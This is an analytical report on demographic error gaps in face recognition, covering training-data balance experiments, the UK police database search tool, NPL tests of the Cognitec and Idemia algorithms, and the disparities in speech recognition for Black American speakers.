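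The test results do not support the claim that the industry as a whole had fixed the problem by 2026. At least one identification algorithm kept every group within a factor of three, which counts against the pessimistic claim that large gaps are unavoidable. The Federation forecasts that companies can reduce the gaps in the near term but not eliminate them. The forecast has no date or target ratio, so it cannot be judged yet.

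## The belief that balanced training data would close the gaps

Many people who expected the gaps to close argued that software makes more errors on groups that are rare in its training photos, so adding photos of those groups should remove the gap. When Microsoft announced its improved gender classifier in 2018, it said that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". Microsoft held that training photos also had to vary in hairstyle, jewelry and eyewear, and its engineers had changed the classifier as well as the data. Later accounts simplified this. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, credits the improvement to balanced datasets alone.

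Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave a similar explanation on Twitter in June 2020. PULSE, a program that generates sharp portraits from blurred ones, had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man. LeCun blamed training photos that mostly showed white people, and wrote that the same program trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of the 2018 audit, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun later agreed that bias has other causes. No experiment can settle the part of their dispute about who is responsible for harm, but several groups have tested whether balanced data produce equal error rates.

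### How scarce data could raise false matches

A face recognition network learns to tell apart the people in its training photos. If only a few of them are Black, it can separate them largely by skin color, and training does little to teach it the finer differences between Black faces. The Federation describes the extreme case of a training set with one Black person, where the network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person. When a network trained on few Black faces later compares two Black strangers, it gives them similar feature vectors and a high similarity score, so more of these pairs pass the threshold for a match.

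Algorithms from different regions offer some support for this belief. The Federation cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms did the reverse. Some Chinese algorithms in NIST's 2019 report also lacked the usual gap in false matches for East Asian faces. Training photos are the most likely explanation, but the developers didn't publish them. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) noted that the racial mix of training photos had affected older algorithms, but that no relevant results yet existed for deep neural networks, the kind of algorithm in use today.

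In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained networks on photos of one racial group at a time and tested them on pairs of photos from all four groups in Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a common test set. The table shows the percentage of pairs that one type of network, ArcFace, classified correctly.

| Trained only on | African faces | Asian faces | White faces | Indian faces |
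|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian faces | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| White faces | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian faces | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The network trained on white faces did far worse on African faces, as the theory predicts. But the same network was the best on Asian faces, and the networks trained on African or white faces both did better on Indian faces than the one trained on Indian faces. Training on more faces from a group was therefore not always an advantage.

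### Equal numbers of men and women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, ran the most direct test of balancing by sex. They trained the same network 42 times, using two photo collections, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. When the training set had equal numbers of both, the network was still more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons, with one tie and one in which it was more accurate for women.

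The next table gives the false non-match rates for white people in mugshots, calculated from the accuracies of the best combination of photos and method. All five training sets had the same number of people and photos.

| Women's share of training photos | Men wrongly rejected | Women wrongly rejected | Higher rate / lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 4.4 |
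| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 4.0 (men higher) |

The mix mattered, since women's error rate halved between the first row and the third. But on all four test sets, the gap was smallest when three quarters of the photos showed women. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its tables and conclusion support this.) Raising the share of photos showing women from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap mostly because men's error rate rose by 0.65 points, while women's fell by only 0.12.

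Balancing can also hurt the group it is supposed to help. To balance the larger collection, the researchers had to discard about half the photos of men. The network then wrongly rejected 0.91% of white women's mugshot pairs, compared with 0.61% when trained on the full collection. Photos of men evidently helped it recognize women. A company that adds photos of women instead of deleting photos of men avoids this loss, so the result is evidence against balancing by deletion, not against collecting more data.

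These accuracies are rates of accepted matches at a fixed false match rate, so they can't show how balancing the training data affects false matches, where NIST found the largest gaps.

### Equal numbers by race

Gwilliam and colleagues built 89 training sets that differed only in their racial mix, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person. When all four groups had equal shares of the training data, ArcFace was correct on 80.7% of white pairs but only 71.7% of African and Asian pairs. When African faces made up 30% and the other groups 23.3% each, the variance in accuracy across the four groups fell from 13.53 to 8.24, and average accuracy hardly changed.

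The exact mix deserves little weight, because chance probably played a large part in the differences. The variance was 12.16 with about 28% African faces, 8.24 with 30% and 9.40 with 40%. More consistently, white faces had the highest accuracy in all 45 mixes closest to equal shares, even when they made up only a fifth of the people. Gwilliam and colleagues concluded that balance can help but is "neither necessary nor sufficient". *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from 16 experiments with different racial mixes, and found that image quality was also crucial.

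A training set with equal numbers of people from each group can still differ between groups in other ways. The photos for the 89 sets came from BUPT-Balancedface, a collection with 7,000 people from each of four groups. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the photo than African and white faces did. In the test photos, faces from all four groups were about as large as the African and white faces in the training set. A network trained on Asian faces was therefore tested on photos framed differently from its training photos, which may partly explain its poor results even on Asian faces.

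Another difficulty is that BUPT-Balancedface puts everyone into one of four groups, so a set balanced across those groups could still contain many Chinese faces but few Filipino ones. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that photos within a group don't contribute equally to accuracy, and proposes choosing training photos by continuous ethnicity scores instead of fixed labels.

In the most recent comparison, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues trained the same network on BUPT-Balancedface and on its unbalanced counterpart, BUPT-Globalface. They tested both versions on RFW and on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which is balanced by sex as well as race. The table compares the Gini coefficients (lower is more equal).

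| Test set and error | Unbalanced training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| RFW, false matches | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| BFW, false matches | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| RFW, false non-matches | 0.064 | 0.135 |
| BFW, false non-matches | 0.135 | 0.198 |

Balanced training nearly halved the inequality in false matches on the BFW test set, which was the best evidence for the theory in any of these experiments. It did not change that inequality on RFW, and inequality in false non-matches rose on both test sets.

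The comparison has two weaknesses. *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2022) lists 2 million photos of 38,000 people in the unbalanced collection and 1.3 million photos of 28,000 in the balanced one, so the two differ in size as well as mix. The false match figures also seem to rest on very few errors. The RFW values in the paper differ in steps of about 0.06, as they would if about 11 false matches were divided among the four groups. A split of 6, 4, 1 and 0 gives a coefficient of 0.64, while 6, 3, 2 and 0 gives 0.58. The BFW values fit a total of about 27. An identical score on RFW is therefore weak evidence that balance has no effect.

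Linghu and colleagues suggest that balanced training data might not be enough, because it may improve a group's average score without changing the rare pairs of strangers with unusually high scores, which cause false matches. Their training method finds the ten most similar strangers of the same ethnicity in each batch of photos and pushes their feature vectors further apart. With a larger network, it lowered the false match coefficient on BFW from 0.641 to 0.344. With the smaller network on RFW, the coefficient fell from 0.637 to 0.577, a difference that a single false match could account for.

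### Hair, beards and lighting

Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame, which ran the 42 trainings, looked for causes in the photos instead. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) found that women still had worse results when the researchers used only photos with neutral expressions, level heads or uncovered foreheads. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) reported that hairstyles cover more of women's faces than men's on average, and that women's faces differ less from one another than men's do.

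Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, traced part of that smaller variation to beards. Their software detected facial hair in 70% of the white men's mugshots and 90% of the Black men's. A bearded man and a clean-shaven one look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so beards reduce false matches among men but not among women. The researchers reported that the gap between the sexes "largely disappears" once photos with beards or bald heads are removed and men and women are matched on how much hair covers the face. This held for two networks and for both Black and white people. One of the networks showed the gap before this adjustment even though it had been trained on equal numbers of men and women.

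The same laboratory got less consistent results with celebrity photos from the web. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) paired men and women whose visible face areas overlapped by more than 90%. This reduced the difference between the sexes in scores for photos of the same person by an average of 24%. In scores for photos of different people, the difference shrank by 27% among Black people but grew by 88% among white people and more than doubled among Indians. Hairstyle may explain most of the gap in mugshots, but it doesn't in every set of photos.

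Wu and Bowyer also showed that several supposedly balanced collections, including BUPT-Balancedface, varied widely in brightness, head pose and image quality. They then selected a better-controlled test set from one large collection. With these controls, the false match rate for Asian women fell from 27 to 16 times the rate for white men, but the rate for Black women fell only from 31 to 30 times, so poor photos accounted for a good part of the gap for Asian women and almost none of the gap for Black women.

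Skin color may also matter less than Microsoft's explanation implied, at least for gender classifiers. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers changed one feature of a face at a time. Hair length, age and facial hair affected the classifiers' bias, but skin color did not.

Users still face the gap, because an airport can't control travelers' hairstyles or facial hair. If hairstyles cause a gap, adding more women to the training photos is unlikely to close it. Training the network to rely less on hair may work better.

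### The design of the network

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the training data balanced by sex and varied the network. They ran 355 trainings with 29 network designs and several training settings. For each photo, they counted how many photos of other people the network ranked as closer matches than a photo of the same person, then compared the average count for men and women. The gap between these averages varied widely between designs. Among the reasonably accurate networks, it was only weakly correlated with error rate, at 0.11 on one photo collection and 0.29 on the other.

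They then had a program search for designs that were both accurate and fair. On the larger collection, the best design it found had a gap of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the best existing design, at about the same error rate. On the smaller one, they combined a new design with a known remedy, deliberately mislabelling some training photos of the group with better results. The gap fell from 2.18 to 0.03, but the error rate rose from 3.25% to 5.20%, and the same remedy more than doubled the gap in two other new designs. Dooley and colleagues concluded that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Because they didn't vary the balance of the data, their results show that design affects the size of a gap, but not that it matters more than data.

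Another experiment makes network design a less likely explanation for why face recognition keeps working worst for the same groups. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested one commercial system and seven open-source ones on AI-generated faces of 4,991 invented people from 18 ancestry groups. On passport-style photos, the groups hardly differed. On simulated security footage, false match rates were double or triple the average for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and close to zero for Europeans. The groups ranked in much the same order across systems, and newer systems were more accurate but not fairer. The developers may all have used training photos with similar imbalances, so the shared ranking is compatible with the theory that unbalanced data causes the gaps, which Geradts did not test.

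Generated faces can create gaps of their own. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones, and using a second image generator halved the measured bias. On real photos, white faces again had by far the fewest false matches. The commercial system ranked the groups in the same order on one collection of real photos as on the generated faces, but the order varied across the real-photo tests. With the open-source systems, the false match rate for Black faces was below average on BFW and well above average on RFW.

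### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also adjust the network's output without changing the network. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group, which can equalize false match rates exactly but can also create a gap in false rejections. In the bell curves from the first section, strangers in group B score half a standard deviation higher than strangers in group A. If same-person scores in both groups center on seven standard deviations above the middle of group A's curve for strangers, a threshold of four wrongly rejects 0.13% of same-person pairs in each group. Raising group B's threshold to 4.5 makes the false match rates equal, but the software then rejects 0.62% of group B's same-person pairs, almost five times group A's rate. Linghu and colleagues add that such corrections don't make the system more accurate overall.

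Forensic laboratories face a similar choice between one method for everyone and a separate method for each group when they convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the photos show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts found that a single conversion for everyone overstated the evidence against South Asian and African people and understated it against Europeans, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes. Using a separate conversion for each group did not improve the overall quality of the ratios.

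Geradts also tested score normalization, which works without identifying anyone's group. The software compares the photo with 600 strangers of mixed origin and takes the 100 highest scores. It then calculates how many standard deviations the suspect's score lies above the average of those 100. If a suspect scores 0.50 and the 100 closest strangers average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the normalized score is 2. If the face resembles many strangers, so that the closest 100 average 0.46 with the same standard deviation, the normalized score is only 0.8.

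On simulated video, this cut the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest's from 33 to 12 and reduced false non-matches from 53% to 30%, but it did not narrow the gap between women and men. On real faces degraded to the quality of security footage, the ratio between racial groups fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. Gaps remained, but these reductions were larger and more consistent than those from balanced training data in the experiments above.

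### What the theory could predict

Adding training data for a group helps most when the group is almost absent from it. In the experiment with mugshots of white people, raising women's share of the photos from zero to a quarter cut their error rate by 1.6 percentage points. Raising it to half cut the error rate by another 0.9 points, and raising it to three quarters cut it by another 0.1. Someone who saw only the first gain could easily have expected the gap to vanish. Microsoft's rapid improvement in 2018 may have been an early gain of this kind, and it was in gender classification, not face recognition.

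Outsiders would need to know how unbalanced a company's data still are to use the theory for a forecast, and companies rarely disclose this. The public experiments also used training sets of fewer than 6 million photos, while the Federation says that those at Google and Meta may exceed 100 million. Much larger and more varied collections might close gaps that these experiments could not, but leading vendors' mixed results in NIST's tests give little reason to expect this.

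The claim that training on more photos of a neglected group reduces errors for that group was partly right. It held for East Asian faces with some Chinese algorithms and for women in mugshots, but not for the Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-Balancedface. The stronger claim, that equal numbers of photos produce equal error rates, did not hold for either sex or race. It is still disputed how much of the gap in today's commercial systems comes from their training data.

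## The British police search tool and its replacement

A better algorithm protects people only once it is in use. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, published two tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. One found large error gaps in the face recognition software that police forces across the country were using. The other found that the software the ministry had bought to replace it made no errors at some settings.

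### A search of 19 million custody photos

The Police National Database went live in 2011 so that forces could share intelligence. An inquiry had recommended such a system after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the first test, the database gained a face search in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021. Officers can compare a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million photos taken of people in police custody. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The software lists possible matches, and a trained operator examines them and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

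The algorithm comes from the German company Cognitec, which released this version, 5.5, in 2020. By December 2025 Cognitec was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Officials already had some warning of the gaps. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the Home Office tested the upgraded search in 2022. The upgrade found seven times as many correct matches as the previous search, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results varied between racial groups.

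### What NPL measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photos of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some photos imitated custody portraits, and others were selfies, ordinary camera shots, or phone pictures like those an officer might take in the street. Researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

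With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The gaps appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. The table shows the share of those searches that returned a false match (the FPIR) and the share of people in the database whom the software found.

| Threshold | People found | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
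| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had a false positive rate almost 100 times that of white women, whose rate was 0.1%. The exact ratio is uncertain because the standard error of the 0.04% rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if a single volunteer had caused all the false positives. But the gap was far too large to be chance. Whether it grew or shrank at a lower threshold depends on the measure. Between 0.80 and 0.70, the false positive rate for Black people fell from over 100 times the rate for white people to about 4 times, while the difference between the two rates grew from 5 percentage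 points to 39.

These rates do not apply directly to the national database, which is about 100 times larger and probably has groups of very unequal size. In the arrest figures NPL used, white men outnumbered Black women by 68 to one. If the database has a similar mix, the larger number of white men would narrow the gap per search.

The harm from a false match falls on the stranger whose custody photo comes up. NPL estimated who these strangers would be if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, in the balanced test database, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they accounted for 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

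### A month at a stricter threshold

The Home Office received NPL's initial findings between March and October 2024, according to *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025). Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex, but the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and police leaders restored the old threshold the following month.

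On NPL's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated every false positive but also lost about 7 of every 99 correct matches. In police use, the share of searches that returned anyone fell from 56% to 14%. If the same were true of police photos as of NPL's, most of the lost results would have been wrong. But police photos are often dark or blurred, which lowers the scores of correct matches too, so the forces may have lost many good leads. Both percentages include searches that returned the wrong person, so they don't show how many useful leads the old threshold produced.

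The stricter setting also created a gap in missed matches. At 0.90, the software missed 17% of Black men who were in the database and 1% of Asian men. NPL considers a missed match of little consequence to the person in the photo, who is treated as someone with no custody record, but it matters more to the victim of the crime.

In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the reversal was "not taken lightly" and best protected the public from dangerous people. The council reissued its training and guidance and relied on officers to catch the errors. Pete Fussey, who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". Answering that for this algorithm would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which the police have not published.

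### What officials said in the meantime

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until 4 December 2025. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that police leaders encouraged wider use of the search in the meantime. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" not to have been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

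When the Home Office did publish the results, it wrote that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". It and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office said that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that, and at those thresholds the gaps in false positives were large. If the police used such a setting, the "limited set of circumstances" included ordinary searches for people who weren't in the database.

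The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, described "a concerning in-built bias". DIGIT reported that the association knew of nobody the tool had harmed, but attributed this to luck more than design. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

The government's announcement that day also included a claim by Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, that live face recognition, a separate system that scans passers-by, "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The available figures from street use are too small to test this. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025)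 reports that the Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts from 3.1 million images, eight of them involving people from ethnic minorities. Interpreting that share also requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras.

### The replacement

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test says that the ministry held an open competition, which included trials of the bidders' software, and chose an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face matching service. Idemia's record in NIST's tests was better than most.

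The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the first test with the same volunteers and photos. The new software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between the two produced no missed or false matches for any group.

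A looser threshold allows a fairer comparison between the old and new software, because both then make some mistakes. The next table uses the settings at which their overall false positive rates were closest. The two companies' scores are on different scales.

| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
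| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Black women still had the highest false positive rate with Idemia's algorithm, but it was less than five times the lowest group's. White people had more false positives than before. This is strong evidence that the replacement is fairer as well as more accurate, since the photos, the people and nearly all of the database were the same for both algorithms.

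### What "no statistically significant bias" rests on

The Home Office's summary of the result states that the algorithm can be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Its spokesperson told reporters that the algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", omitting the condition about settings.

The broader version of the claim is wrong. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match. The rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41, a significant difference. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the software missed significantly more women than men, and more Black people than Asian people.

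The differences by race and sex at 2,010 were close to statistically significant. Black women had a false positive rate of 9.1%, Black men 3.6% and white women 3.2%. NPL tested all six groups together and got a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the groups' true rates were equal.) In its report on Cognitec's algorithm, NPL had instead compared Black women directly with Black men. The same comparison for Idemia, calculated from the published rates and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.03. That result could still be due to chance, since it is one of several possible comparisons, but the finding of "not significant" depended on the choice of test.

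A finding of no significant difference also means little unless readers know the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. NPL did not report power, but its standard errors allow an estimate. At 2,010, a direct comparison of Black women with white women would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 percentage points, and would usually have missed a difference of 3 points.

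At the recommended kind of setting, around 3,500, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, so there were no errors to compare. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08% if the searches were independent. They weren't, because each volunteer supplied about ten photos, and a face that resembles a stranger's in one photo probably does in others. Only 60 volunteers were Black women, so the test can't rule out that as many as 5% of Black women have a lookalike in a database of this size whom the software would confuse with them.

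The old software could have met the same standard for false positives. At 0.85, NPL judged the differences between groups too small to be significant, and at 0.90 there were no false positives. Idemia's algorithm did better because it produced no false positives and missed no one, whereas Cognitec's missed 2.6% of people at 0.85 and 8.1% at 0.90.

Whether that advantage will last in police work depends on the size of the database and the quality of the photos. As the threshold rose from 1,860 to 2,343, Idemia's false positive rate halved roughly every 150 points. If that continued, a threshold of 3,500 would produce a false match in about one in 200 searches of 19 million photos. This extrapolates well beyond the measured range, but it suggests that the software could handle a national database.

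Poor photos are a bigger worry. NPL's volunteers mostly faced the camera, with about 200 pixels between their eyes. A blurred face from a security camera will score lower, even against the right person's custody photo, and the software may miss the match at a threshold of 3,500. Forces would then have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower threshold, and below 3,052 the gaps begin to return. The Home Office allows the police to change the settings nationally once the service is running.

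### What inspectors found in November 2026

The Home Office planned to try out the new algorithm in police work in early 2026 and expected it to be in operation that year. By late November, there was no public confirmation that it had replaced Cognitec's.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported on these searches on 11 November. According to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests the old software was still in use when they inspected, although they may have relied on NPL's results.

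The inspectors' findings about officers were more damaging, because the police had answered every criticism of the software by pointing to human checks. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photos). Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a few cases, relying on the results led to what the inspectors called inappropriate investigative action. Users had also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces, and forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

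CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% of them, about 215,000, returned at least one possible match that somebody had to check. That share is far above the 14% recorded under the stricter threshold in 2024, so the police had evidently not gone back to that threshold.

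The data protection regulator found similar weaknesses. In August 2026 it reported lower compliance for searches of stored photos than for live cameras, and told forces to check their systems for accuracy and bias, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, promised a new law, with specific legal powers for such searches and an independent body that could enforce standards.

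### Which official claims held up

The claim that Idemia's algorithm has settings with no significant demographic variation held on NPL's photos. The unqualified claim that it "has no statistically significant bias" held only partly, because significant differences appeared at other settings. No public test has checked either claim on the images police search with. The expectation that the replacement would be running in 2026 cannot be judged until the year ends.

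Police leaders were confident that their safeguards "protect the public from the identified bias", but inspectors found officers who skipped the checks on which that confidence rested. The Home Office said it had "already taken action", and it had bought a replacement, but the only measure known to have reduced the gap in live searches lasted about a month.

A lack of better software explains little of the delay. In 2019, before the 2021 upgrade, NIST named six developers with no detectable gap in false positives, and Cognitec was not one of them. In 2023 NPL tested an NEC algorithm for two British forces and found no demographic variation in searches of stored photos, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. When the inspectors reported in November 2026, police chiefs had known about the bias in their tool for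 26 months.

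## Error gaps in speech recognition and chatbots

Face recognition became much more accurate while large gaps between groups remained. Speech recognition has a similar history, although researchers have measured it less regularly. Chatbots are harder to compare because the best-known test of their bias does not measure error rates for different groups of users.

### The claim of human parity

On 18 October 2016, Microsoft announced software that recognized the words in a conversation as well as a person does. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist. The claim rested on the word error rate (WER), the standard measure of transcription:

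WER = (S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "turn left at the west gate" and the software writes "turn left the best gate now", it has left out "at", replaced "west" with "best" and added "now". That makes three errors in six words, or a WER of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

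Microsoft tested its speech recognition software on two sets of recorded telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. To measure human accuracy, Microsoft sent the Switchboard calls to its usual transcription supplier without revealing the experiment, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017). *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome for professional transcribers, and 5.8% and 11.0% for the software.

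IBM disputed the claim five months later. Its transcribers listened to the recordings more often and heard each sentence in context, and their error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Microsoft's software made 14% more errors than these transcribers on Switchboard and 62% more on CallHome. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". It also reported that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the recordings used to train the software, some in as many as eight conversations.

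In August 2017, Microsoft announced that its software had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard. By then, its researchers considered the human error rate "a moving target" (*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, 2017).

Microsoft never said that its software worked equally well for everyone. In 2016 it listed recognizing all kinds of voices, "regardless of age, accent or ability", as future work, and in 2017 it named accented speech among the unsolved problems. Anyone who read only the headline could easily have missed this. The test also would not have revealed a gap for a dialect that the recordings hardly cover. African American English is a variety of English with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, which many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American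 English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites research showing that several of its common grammatical features, such as "ain't", are rare in Switchboard and other standard collections.

### The 2020 test of five companies

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short excerpts from each group, 19.8 hours in total, and matched them by excerpt length and the speaker's age and sex. They then compared the software's output with transcripts by human experts.

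| Software | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 2.0 |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |

Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. If transcripts with error rates above 50% count as unusable, the software failed on 23% of excerpts from Black speakers, about 14 times the 1.6% for white speakers.

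Even for white speakers, Microsoft's error rate was three times the record low of 5.1% it had announced in 2017. The software had not necessarily got worse, because the recordings were different and the product may not have been the same as the research system. But the 2017 rate, measured on one set of telephone calls, was evidently a poor predictor of the error rate in other conversations.

Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the two main parts of a speech recognizer. The acoustic model links sounds to words, and the language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The software's vocabulary included at least 98% of the words each group used, so missing words did not explain the gap. Three public language models also predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better on average, possibly because these speakers used fewer different words. But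 the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical short phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the acoustic models.

Error rates also rose with the number of African American English features in a person's speech. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina where people used the most of these features, and 31% in Washington, DC. Rochester, New York, where people used the fewest, had a median of 20%, close to the 18% and 15% for white speakers in two parts of California.

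Poor recording quality probably explains part of the Princeville result. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, point out that the interviewers there used tape recorders. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper had an error rate of 56% on the Princeville tapes, compared with 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town in a professionally recorded documentary. The speakers and topics also differed, so sound quality may not explain the whole difference. Comparing identical phrases does not remove the effect of sound quality, since the same words are harder to recognize on a poor tape. The 16-point gap of 2020 may therefore overstate the effect of dialect, although sound quality would explain much less of the gap if the Washington recordings were good.

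### What the companies and researchers expected

Google told The Verge that fairness was one of its core principles and said "we're committed to making progress in this area". IBM said it would continue to improve its speech products, but neither company named a target or a date. The other three companies had not replied when The Verge published *Personal voice assistants struggle with black voices, new study shows* (2020).

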